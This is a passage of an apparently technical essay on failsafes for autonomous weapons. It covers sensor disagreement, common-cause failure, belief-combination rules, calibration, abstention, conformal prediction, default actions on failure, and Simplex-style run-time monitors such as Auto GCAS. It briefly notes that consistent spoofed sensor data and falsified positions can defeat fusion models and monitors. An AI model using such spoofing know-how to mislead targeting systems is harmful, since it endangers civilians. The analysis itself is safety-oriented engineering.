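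Many of the disagreements followed a pattern. The camera detector alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because small objects reflect few laser pulses. The lidar detector had a larger advantage behind the car than in front of it, probably because the rear camera had a wider lens. The researchers used these patterns to map how reliable each sensor was at each position around the car. A conflict monitor could use a similar map to ignore expected disagreements and respond to unexpected ones. The study measured only missed objects, though, not how often one sensor reports an object that does not exist.

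The sensors may also be measuring different things. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) notes that a mirror reflection can appear as a solid object to a camera and as empty space to lidar. If two sensors record a vehicle four seconds apart while it travels at 15 metres a second, their correct position readings will be 60 metres apart. Software can also match a radar echo to the wrong vehicle. *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization* calls such mismatches a well-known source of navigation error and estimates the risk of a mismatch using the kind of differences used in the chi-square test.

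Alignment matters most for small targets. *LER-YOLO* (2026), a drone detector, addresses shifts of only a few pixels that can separate a tiny drone's visible image from its infrared one. Such a shift can make the software count two objects or report a conflict even when both cameras detect the drone correctly.

### Finding the faulty sensor

A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which reading to reject. Sailors had the same problem with ships' clocks, and an old saying was to take one or three to sea, never two.

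Fusion does not solve this problem and can conceal it. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fusion methods can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault. The fused result can also follow the wrong sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, all five models depended heavily on the camera, so disturbing the camera image severely degraded their results even though the radar data were intact.

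A quality check on each sensor can help find the faulty one. *TriNetra* (Bhise, 2026) calculates a reliability score for an infrared camera from its image alone. The score stayed near 0.78 on clean images but fell to 0.69 with severe blur and 0.53 when excess heat saturated the image. It did not react when the infrared and visible cameras were out of alignment. Detecting that fault requires comparing the two cameras' images, so a system needs both kinds of check.

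Test data are another weakness. Possenti and colleagues found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. They built a toolkit with 94 ways of adding artificial faults to camera, lidar and radar data. This lets researchers test whether software identifies the faulty sensor, but the results depend on how closely the artificial faults resemble real ones.

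### Majority voting and common-cause failure

With three sensors, software can take a majority vote. Suppose each sensor labels an object "launcher" or "lorry" and is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two sensors are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three are (0.1³ = 0.1%), which is 2.8% of the time in total.

A cautious designer could have the system act only when all the sensors agree on a label, and treat any disagreement as a conflict. The system would then act on a wrong label only 0.1% of the time, but it would flag a conflict for 27% of objects. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does after flagging a conflict and how quickly somebody can resolve it.

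Both calculations are valid only if the sensors fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that makes several sensors fail together. If there is a 5% chance of such an event, the majority is wrong 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7% of the time. Adding two more sensors of the same kind would reduce this only to 5.8%, and no number of them could bring it below 5%. Requiring unanimity doesn't help either, because sensors that fail together in the same way still agree.

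A majority vote among three sensors can favour the wrong reading if two of them fail in similar ways. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, water entered at least two of the three sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The water froze in flight and locked two sensors at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. The crew then slowed the aircraft to test its automatic protection against stalling, but the blocked sensors kept it from activating. The third sensor did trigger a stall warning. A majority vote would have favoured the two frozen sensors because their readings differed by only half a degree. French investigators also blamed the crew's lack of training for test flights and their decision to perform the check at low altitude.

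The same kind of fault can activate a protection when it is not needed. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2012) warned in a directive that if two or three of these sensors stick at the same angle, the aircraft may push its nose down so strongly that the pilots cannot counteract it. The US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* describes an A321 on which two sensors jammed during a climb, probably because of freezing water.

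The nuclear industry has led research on failures that share a common cause. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guidance to a US reactor safety study in 1975. A report for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that are likely to fail together because they share features such as a manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The same approach would suit a weapon's sensors. Two cameras from different companies might seem independent but share a power supply, a clock or a classifier trained on the same images of launchers beside trees.

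Even sensors that work on different principles can miss the same objects. In Cao and colleagues' data, the camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed the same object about 21% of the time, but they did so 31.2% of the time. Distance explains part of this, since distant objects are hard for both to detect. But even within ten metres of the car, 5.2% of objects were missed by both, compared with the 2.9% expected if the misses were independent. A designer who multiplies the two failure rates would underestimate how often both sensors fail together.

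### Disagreement about what an object is

The chi-square test works for measurements that software can subtract, such as positions and speeds. Labels such as "launcher" and "lorry" have no numerical difference, so the system needs another method when its sensors disagree about what an object is.

One option is Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. Each sensor assigns beliefs that total 1 to the possible labels. Unlike ordinary probability, the theory allows belief to be assigned to a group of labels, such as "launcher or lorry", or to all of them together, which means "don't know". Dempster's rule multiplies each belief from one sensor by each belief from the other and gives the product to whatever label or group the two have in common. The products of pairs with nothing in common add up to the conflict, *K*. The rule discards the conflict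 and divides what remains by 1 − *K*, so that the beliefs again total 1.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a counterexample to Dempster's rule. His original version concerns two doctors, but the same numbers work for sensors. Suppose a radar gives "launcher" 0.9 and "crane" 0.1, while a camera gives "lorry" 0.9 and "crane" 0.1. The only label they share is "crane", with a product of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so *K* is 0.99. Dempster's rule divides the product by 1 − *K*, which is also 0.01, and the result is 1. The object is now certain to be a crane, even though both sensors gave that label only 0.1. According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), the exact numbers make no difference. If each sensor gave its preferred label 0.6 and "crane" 0.4, "crane" would still be certain. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986),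 Zadeh tried to clarify such disputes by restating the theory in terms of databases.

Researchers have proposed several fixes that handle the conflict differently. The table shows their results for the radar and camera, taken from *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, with a simple average for comparison.

| Rule | Treatment of the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it | Crane 1 |
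| Smets | Assigns it to "none of the listed labels" | Crane 0.01, none of them 0.99 |
| Yager | Assigns it to "don't know" | Crane 0.01, don't know 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | Assigns each part to the labels in dispute | Crane 0.01, launcher or lorry 0.81, launcher or crane 0.09, lorry or crane 0.09 |
| Simple average | Ignores it | Launcher 0.45, lorry 0.45, crane 0.10 |

Yager's rule is a good choice for a failsafe because a high "don't know" value can directly trigger the default action. The Dubois and Prade result is more useful to an analyst because it shows which two labels to investigate. Averaging loses information the failsafe needs, since two hesitant sensors could produce the same result as two confident ones that contradict each other. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* describes another fix, which returns the conflict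 to the labels that caused it, and finds that it behaves much like an average.

Researchers dispute whether Dempster's rule is at fault. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, reports that the researcher Haenni considers Zadeh's example misleading, but objects that Haenni solved a modified version of it. Defenders of the rule also say that users should check *K* before trusting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* calls this "trivially true" but replies that no theory specifies in advance how much conflict is too much.

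The defenders have a good point about the inputs. In the example, the radar gives "lorry" and the camera gives "launcher" a belief of exactly zero, which no real sensor could justify. Suppose the designer considers each sensor only 90% reliable, scales its beliefs down accordingly and moves the remaining 0.1 to "don't know". Dempster's rule then gives "launcher" and "lorry" 0.41 each, "crane" 0.13 and "don't know" 0.05. This discounting removes the absurd certainty in "crane", but the designer has to know how reliable the sensors are, and *Infinite classes* denies that discounting can solve every problem.

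*K* is also an imperfect sign of disagreement, because a high value can come from shared uncertainty as well as from contradiction. If both sensors assign 0.5 to "launcher" and 0.5 to "lorry", their reports are identical, yet *K* is 0.5.

### When a missed detection does not count as conflict

A newer method, presented in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024), adjusts the discount to the amount of conflict. It addresses the problem that averaging two confident sources produces a confident result even if they contradict each other. Suppose a radar assigns 0.95 to "launcher" and a camera assigns 0.95 to "lorry", and each leaves 0.05 for "don't know". Averaging still gives "don't know" only 0.05. The new method calculates the conflict (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90) and, in its simplest form, reduces each source's beliefs by that proportion before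 averaging. "Don't know" then rises to about 0.91, high enough to trigger a failsafe.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested conflict discounting on paired visible and infrared video of drones. In 16% to 22% of the test frames, only one camera's detector found a drone, but the measured conflict never exceeded 0.00000012, so the results were the same with and without the discount.

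When a camera detected nothing, the software recorded "don't know", so that camera never contradicted one that reported a drone. This is reasonable if fog hides the drone, but when one camera raises a false alarm, the other camera's failure to detect anything doesn't count against it. In frames with no drone, the combined system correctly reported none 69% of the time, compared with 89% for infrared alone and 94% for visible light alone. Such frames were rare in the test, and combining the cameras improved detection and location overall. But a weapon that searches mostly empty terrain would mostly record frames with no drone, so false detections would matter much more.

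A better system would weigh a miss by how likely the sensor was to detect the object. In Cao and colleagues' data, the camera detector found 81% of objects within ten metres but only 23% of those more than 50 metres away. A camera miss at close range is therefore good reason to doubt the lidar, while one at long range is weak evidence. To apply this to launchers, engineers would need detection rates for the actual sensors, terrain and weather, including for launchers that a crew has tried to hide.

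The dataset also contained few of the contradictions that the method was meant to catch. When both cameras' detectors found something, they nearly always reported the same drone with high confidence. Suttorp and colleagues therefore showed that the method was useless in those conditions, but not how well it would handle a real contradiction.

### Deception that keeps the sensors in agreement

Every method above depends on the sensors giving different readings, so none can detect a deception that misleads all of them in the same way. False data made consistent across camera and lidar deceived a fusion model in 85.5% of simulated cases (Khan, 2026, *Cross-Modal Phantom*).

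Unusually close agreement can be a warning. With two-dimensional positions and correct error estimates, d² should average 2. If it stays near 0.2 for hundreds of checks, the stated errors may be too large, or the readings may share a source. For example, a drone's radar and camera might both take the drone's own position from the same satellite receiver. If that receiver is wrong, both will place the launcher in the wrong spot, and the shared error will cancel when the software subtracts one position from the other.

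However, a monitor that looks for suspiciously close agreement between sensors would miss a false signal that includes realistic random errors. Sensors that measure different physical properties give more protection, which is why missile-warning systems seek to confirm satellite detections with radar. But a heat sensor will not expose a decoy that the enemy has heated.

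## How a system recognises that its data are too poor to judge

A classifier can be wrong even when its sensors agree. If fog blurs a timber lorry in both the visible and the infrared image, the two cameras still place it at the same spot, so comparing the two positions reveals no conflict. Most classifiers will pick a label anyway, despite the poor images. A safer system estimates whether it has enough information to judge, and abstains if it does not.

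### Why a confidence score is not a probability

A neural network first calculates a raw score for each label it knows. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the raw score for label *k*, and the sum runs over all the labels. If "launcher" scores 4 and "lorry" scores 1, the confidence in "launcher" is 0.95. This number reflects only how far one raw score exceeds the other. It looks like a probability, but the formula doesn't measure how often the network is right when its confidence is 0.95. The formula also divides a total of 1 among the known labels, so it must classify a combine harvester as some mixture of launcher and lorry.

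A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error. This measure groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

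| Images | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 most confident | 0.99 | 776 (97%) | 2 points |
| 200 least confident | 0.80 | 124 (62%) | 18 points |

The calibration error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2 points.

Engineers often correct such gaps with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a number chosen using labelled images that the network did not train on. Dividing by 2 in the launcher example lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.82. The better probabilities help anyone weighing the harm of a false target against the harm of a missed one, but the scaling barely changes which images have the lowest confidence. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on photographs, it improved calibration but left the quality of abstention largely unchanged. A network that gave every image a confidence of 0.9 and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet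 its scores would not help anyone choose which images to check.

### Confidence thresholds and the work they create

The simplest rule is for the system to abstain when its confidence in its top answer is below a threshold. In the example, referring the 200 images with the lowest confidence to an analyst leaves 24 errors in the other 800, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3%. Referring 200 images at random would leave about 80 errors, and a perfect ranking would leave none. *ShiftGuard* (2026) cites large comparisons in which simple confidence scores were hard to beat on well-trained image classifiers.

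Now suppose smoke degrades the images. The classifier makes 200 errors instead of 100, but its confidence hardly drops, so the same threshold still refers 200 images to the analyst. Of these, 80 are errors, which leaves 120 errors in the 800 images that nobody checks. The error rate among accepted labels is now 15%, five times the earlier rate.

A model's confidence can stay high even when it has much less information. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos with only a third of the usual frames, and its confidence fell only modestly. Designers therefore have good reason to check the data directly, for example by requiring a minimum number of clear frames before the system uses the confidence score.

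Referrals also take time. At three minutes each, 100 referrals a day take five hours. With the clean images above, the classifier would have labelled about 62 of those 100 correctly, so the analyst would spend roughly eight minutes for each error found. A stricter threshold would catch more errors, but a growing share of the extra work would go on checking correct labels. If bad weather tripled the referrals, the work would take 15 hours, and a short-staffed headquarters might well relax the threshold even though bad weather is when it most needs a strict one.

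These figures also hold only if the analyst corrects every error. An analyst who sees only the same smoky image may do no better than the classifier, and may need an image taken from another angle or at another time.

### Disagreement among several models

Another method trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compares their answers. The networks tend to agree on easy images and differ on hard ones. Rabanser and Papernot combined five networks this way on a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. This method came closer to ranking the images in the ideal order than the other three scoring methods they compared.

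Running five networks takes about five times the computation, which is a burden on a small drone. Networks trained on the same images can also share a mistake, such as treating trees as a sign of a launcher.

Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation than a full ensemble. It runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answer varies. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, ran ten passes on radar images of ships. The variation was almost useless for recognising a type of ship that was missing from the training data. They applied dropout only to a small final part of the network, which probably explains much of the failure, so the result is weak evidence about full ensembles.

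### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some software tries to directly detect inputs that are unlike its training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes the general method, which is to calculate a score for each input and reject the input if the score reaches a threshold. One common score is the distance between the network's internal features for the new image and the average features of each known type.

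Awais and colleagues tested several scores on two public sets of radar images, each containing cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They removed one type from the training data, then measured how well each score separated that type from the other two. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar ship gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the best result from six models in each case, which slightly overstates how well every method performs.

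| Image set | Type left out | Low confidence | Dropout variation | Distance from known types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 63% | 52% | 60% |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42% | 49% | 66% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 43% | 50% | 88% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 46% | 50% | 58% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75% | 52% | 83% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58% | 52% | 48% |

Confidence did worse than guessing in three of the six cases, because the networks tended to be more confident about ships they had never seen than about familiar ones. Distance did better overall, but it scored 88% for tankers in one set and 48% in the other, so a buyer who saw only the first result would badly overestimate how well it did on the second set. Distance was also poor at finding ordinary mistakes among familiar types, so a system probably needs a confidence check as well.

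*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a more basic reason for such failures. A distance score shows whether the network's features are unusual, not whether the object is unfamiliar. If the network learned to recognise trees, an unfamiliar object such as a combine harvester will produce ordinary features when it is beside a wood.

The opposite error is to reject a familiar type because the particular example is new. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026), a study of recognising ships by sound, reports that a detector wrongly rejected 30.0% of clips from vessels in the training data and 45.1% of clips from other vessels of the same types. Its AUROC for separating known from unknown types fell from 71% to 54%. A navy that tests a detector on recordings of its own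 ships could get a much better result than it would on an enemy's ships.

Results with simulated jamming are more encouraging. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that separates an aircraft's radar echo from jamming, and found that its features were still useful for rejecting unknown targets. But the network was trained and tested on the same few kinds of jamming, and an enemy could use others.

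### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any classifier, but a bad one will produce larger sets.

The engineer takes *n* labelled images held out from training and chooses a permitted miss rate, α. For each image, the software calculates a score for how badly the true label fits, for instance 1 minus the network's confidence in that label. It sorts these scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new image, the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

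Suppose there are 99 held-out images and α is 0.1. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the 90th smallest score happens to be 0.70. The set will then include every label with a confidence of at least 0.30. These new images are invented:

| Launcher | Lorry | Crane | Tractor | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Launcher |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Launcher or lorry |
| 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | Empty |

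The guarantee comes from counting. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the 99 held-out ones, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label. In general:

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

*X* is the new image, *Y* is its true label and *C*(*X*) is the set.

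Only a set with exactly one label gives a usable answer, so the system should refer every other case. A set with several labels means the data cannot separate them, and an empty set means no label fits well enough. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, call the first kind of referral ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection.

A set of two labels is useful because an operator who sees both possibilities knows what to look for next. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) follows the same principle with a different method. When the evidence is unclear, its classifier is meant to report that an aircraft may be either a bomber or a civilian airliner until more evidence arrives.

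The guarantee is easy to misread, because it covers all the sets and not just the single-label ones that the system acts on. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work out the difference for a classifier with two labels. An empty set always misses the true label, and a set with both labels never does. All the remaining misses must fall on single-label sets:

error rate among accepted labels = (α − P(empty)) / P(single)

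Suppose α is 0.05 and the software processes 1,000 images. It returns both labels for 600, one label for 400 and no empty sets. About 50 sets miss the true label, and all of them are among the 400 accepted cases, where the error rate is therefore about 12.5%. A commander who took "95%" to describe the accepted labels would expect 20 errors. An engineer can still use the formula to estimate the error rate without knowing any of the true labels, by counting the sets of each size.

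The guarantee is also an average over all types of object. If 2% of the images show ambulances, a system could miss every ambulance and still meet a 90% target.

### When new data do not resemble the held-out data

The counting argument fails if the new image comes from different conditions. Fog or a cracked lens can lower the scores of true labels, and new camouflage or an adversary's deliberate changes can make a wrong label fit better than the right one. If the object's type is not on the list, no set can contain the right answer. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, warn, without presenting measurements, that a target-recognition system might do well in clear weather but fail in fog or against camouflage.

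Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured the effect on civilian images. They tested three models that match images to written descriptions, using ordinary photographs to set thresholds so that each model's set of possible labels would include the true one 90% of the time. On photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers, the sets included the true label 81.7%, 64.9% and 73.9% of the time.

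With sketches instead of photographs, the sets for all three still contained the right label about 86% of the time overall. But for 10% to 12% of object types the figure was below 70%, and for the worst type the sets never contained the right label. The models' performance on ordinary photographs barely indicated which types would fail, so a force could not have identified them in advance from its original test results.

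Referring uncertain cases helped, but it would create a lot of review work. When Sharma and Dutta set aside every sketch whose prediction set held more than five labels, the remaining sets contained the true label 88% to 90% of the time. Depending on the model, this meant referring between 26% and 53% of the sketches. At those rates, a headquarters receiving 1,000 images a day would need 13 to 26.5 hours of review daily, assuming three minutes per referred image. Accepting only single-label sets would mean referring even more.

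Repairs have similar drawbacks. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold using unlabelled images from the new conditions, which recovers some of the lost reliability but makes the sets larger. Sharma and Dutta set a separate threshold for each type, which raised one model's reliability on the worst type in the sketches from zero to 75%. This required labelled sketches of every type, and a force facing new camouflage is unlikely to have equivalent labelled images.

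*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains why no method can avoid such drawbacks entirely. If the data can change in any way, a guarantee must either rest on an assumption about the change or allow the system to abstain. Some theoretical methods can reject a whole batch of data instead of judging each item. That would be useful when fog covers an entire region and the safest course may be to set aside all of the morning's images.

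Classifiers become worse at deciding when to abstain as image quality falls. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on photographs with increasing levels of artificial corruption and found that, at each step, the ranking of images by confidence moved further from the ideal and the accepted images included more confident errors. Making a classifier harder to fool does not necessarily solve this. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a model can become more accurate under attack and still abstain badly if the attack changes the order of its confidence scores.

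Radar and infrared tests show the same weakness. Awais and colleagues trained models on ship images from one satellite and tested them on images from another. One model labelled almost everything a cargo ship, recognising 99.8% of cargo ships, 0.3% of fishing boats and no tankers. Its overall accuracy was still 64.5%, which made it look moderately good.

Suttorp and colleagues built a drone detector that combines visible and infrared cameras and was meant to withhold its answer when its combined uncertainty was too high. This check never stopped an answer, because the lowest cut-off they tried was 0.05 and the uncertainty never exceeded 0.046 when the system favoured reporting a drone. Calibration was worst in the scenes that were hardest for the infrared camera, where a drone is about as warm as its background. The calibration error there was at least 14 points, compared with 5.7 for the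 combined system across the whole test. The infrared detector also estimated how precisely it had located a drone, but this estimate was little better than chance at identifying badly placed bounding boxes, with an AUROC of 56%.

Zhou and colleagues' 2025 review of radar target recognition still lists uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar targets as future work.

### A warning screen for submarines

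*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) shows what abstention might look like to an operator. The white paper, by the German defence electronics company HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a hypothetical submarine whose periscope camera scans the horizon while software marks each vessel and labels it civilian or military.

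The software labels two vessels civilian but cannot classify a third. It puts a red box around that vessel and displays a warning that the classifier needs the officer's help. For each label, the warning shows the confidence and whether a mistake would harm the submarine or civilians. The officer must click to continue, and the software records the click. A heat map for each label then appears. The officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

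This design is sensible because it presents the doubt as a choice between two named possibilities and lets the officer get better information by zooming in. However, the screens are schematic mock-ups, and the white paper reports no user tests or sea trials. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB demonstrate the classifier on a single "specifically chosen" image of a whaling ship. The classifier's top labels were "training ship" at 28%, which they treat as civilian, and "patrol boat" at 20%, which they treat as military. Many training ships belong to navies, so it is questionable to treat the first label as civilian.

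They suggest that the low, similar scores show the system detecting its own uncertainty about a kind of vessel it had probably never seen, but one image is not enough to establish this. In the radar tests by Awais and colleagues, networks were often more confident about unfamiliar ships than familiar ones, and a whaling ship labelled "patrol boat" with a confidence of 0.95 would trigger no warning. The description of the interface also gives no confidence threshold, so the number of warnings an officer would receive during a watch in a busy strait is unknown.

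## Which default action follows a failed check

Designers have to choose the default action separately for each weapon, and often for each phase of a mission, because the time available and the contact with a human differ. The officer on HENSOLDT's hypothetical submarine has time to zoom in on an unidentified vessel before deciding what to do. A ship's crew with a missile 20 seconds away does not have that time, and a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an officer's decision.

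### The possible defaults

| Default action | What it needs in order to work | When it is a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | A platform that can carry on safely without shooting | The platform is under attack |
| Abort the attack | Time to steer away and somewhere harmless to come down | The weapon is in its last seconds of flight |
| Loiter | Fuel, a reliable position and safe airspace | Enemy air defences are nearby |
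| Return | Reliable navigation and friendly forces that recognise the aircraft | Spoofing has falsified its position |
| Disarm | A mechanism that works even if the sensors have failed | The enemy could recover the weapon |
| Continue only against an approved target | A precise record of the operator's choice and a way to find the same object again | Civilians may have arrived since the approval |
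| Switch to a simpler controller | A tested controller that can work with the remaining sensors | Both controllers rely on the same bad data |
| Ask an operator | A working link, usable data and enough time | An answer would come too late |

A drone can combine several default actions, for instance by disarming and loitering while it waits for an operator. The type of vehicle also limits the choice. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that a ground vehicle or a drone that takes off vertically can stop in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so engineers calculate circles that it can safely fly.

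If a failed check returns control to a person, the strike can still go ahead because the operator may approve the wrong target, whereas a drone that disarms itself prevents the strike without anyone's help. The US directive accepts either response from a weapon that cannot keep to its limits. But the operator may not answer, so a designer who chooses to return control must also decide what the weapon does if no answer comes.

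One default is to continue attacking a target that a human has already approved. The Department of Defense allowed this in its 2012 rule on lost links, but the approval may be out of date. For example, an operator might approve a strike on a launcher at 14:00 and lose contact with the drone at 14:05. If a bus full of civilians parks beside the launcher at 14:20, the approval still stands, although the operator would probably have withdrawn it.

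### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks a system during operation and can override it. The classic design is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Simplex lets engineers use a complex controller they cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, by adding a monitor, a simple controller they can verify, and a rule for switching between the two controllers.

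1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "turn left and accelerate".
2. The monitor predicts where the command would leave the vehicle a fraction of a second later.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. A release rule determines when the complex controller may resume.

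The third step matters because a vehicle can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the limits, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The system has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable.

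A vehicle moving at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*² / 2*a* to stop. A hypothetical drone that flies at 40 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 160 metres, so it would overshoot by that much if the monitor waited until it reached the edge of its permitted area. The drone also covers 4 metres between checks if the monitor runs ten times a second. If its position estimate could be wrong by 50 metres, the simple controller has to take over at least 214 metres from the edge.

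Larger margins make the system safer but less useful. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that Simplex succeeds only if its switching rule is safe without sacrificing too much performance. The rule for returning control involves a similar choice. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger passes, and latched if it waits for a separate condition, such as a reset by a human operator. An unlatched monitor can switch back and forth rapidly near a limit, which is tolerable when it is correcting steering but alarming when it controls permission to fire.

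The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the design's guarantee fails if the simple controller or the monitor does not run correctly. Spoofing can also defeat the design, because a monitor that receives a false position will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. The software checks each backup plan during operation, so even a neural network can propose the plans. In a simulation, this prevented collisions among groups of F-16 fighters even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. In designs of this kind, if the backup controller cannot find a new safe plan, the vehicle follows the last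 one that passed the check. That works for avoiding aircraft whose movements the software can predict, but it would be riskier for a weapon diverting to a field that was empty when the plan was checked, because people may have entered it since.

### A monitor that takes control from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this design to American fighter jets. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to pull out. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

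In Auto GCAS, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The software continually predicts the path an automatic recovery would follow and compares it with a stored terrain map. It starts the recovery if that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

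Defaulting to human control would have killed the student. The same system, however, defaults to human control when it is itself faulty. Its requirements forbid an automatic recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because faulty navigation data could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

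The designers ranked their goals as doing no harm, not interfering and preventing collisions, in that order. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which helps explain why preventing collisions came last. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

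The problem Auto GCAS solves is easier than the one a weapon's failsafe would face. Terrain is stationary and undisguised, and a conscious pilot almost never intends to fly into it. A weapon is meant to hit something, and its speed, height and direction may look the same in a correct strike as in a terrible mistake.

### What a monitor can check

A monitor works best with limits that engineers can write as inequalities on measured quantities. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart. For an armed drone, the limits might be a mission time of at most 30 minutes, an altitude of at least 300 metres and a position inside a marked area. A monitor can also check whether the link works and whether the difference between two sensors' readings exceeds a chi-square threshold.

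A system cannot check whether a person is a civilian the way it can check the person's position, because civilian status depends on role and conduct, which no sensor measures directly. A man carrying a long object might be a soldier with a rifle or a farmer with a tool, and a correct reading of his position doesn't show which he is.

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that search for passing civilians and for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an engagement when they detect either. This is useful as long as a failure to detect either is not treated as authorisation to attack. The detector would probably be another learned classifier, with the same problems in fog or unfamiliar terrain as the model it checks. If it misses one civilian in ten, the monitor that relies on it will miss them too, however carefully engineers have verified the switching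 rule.

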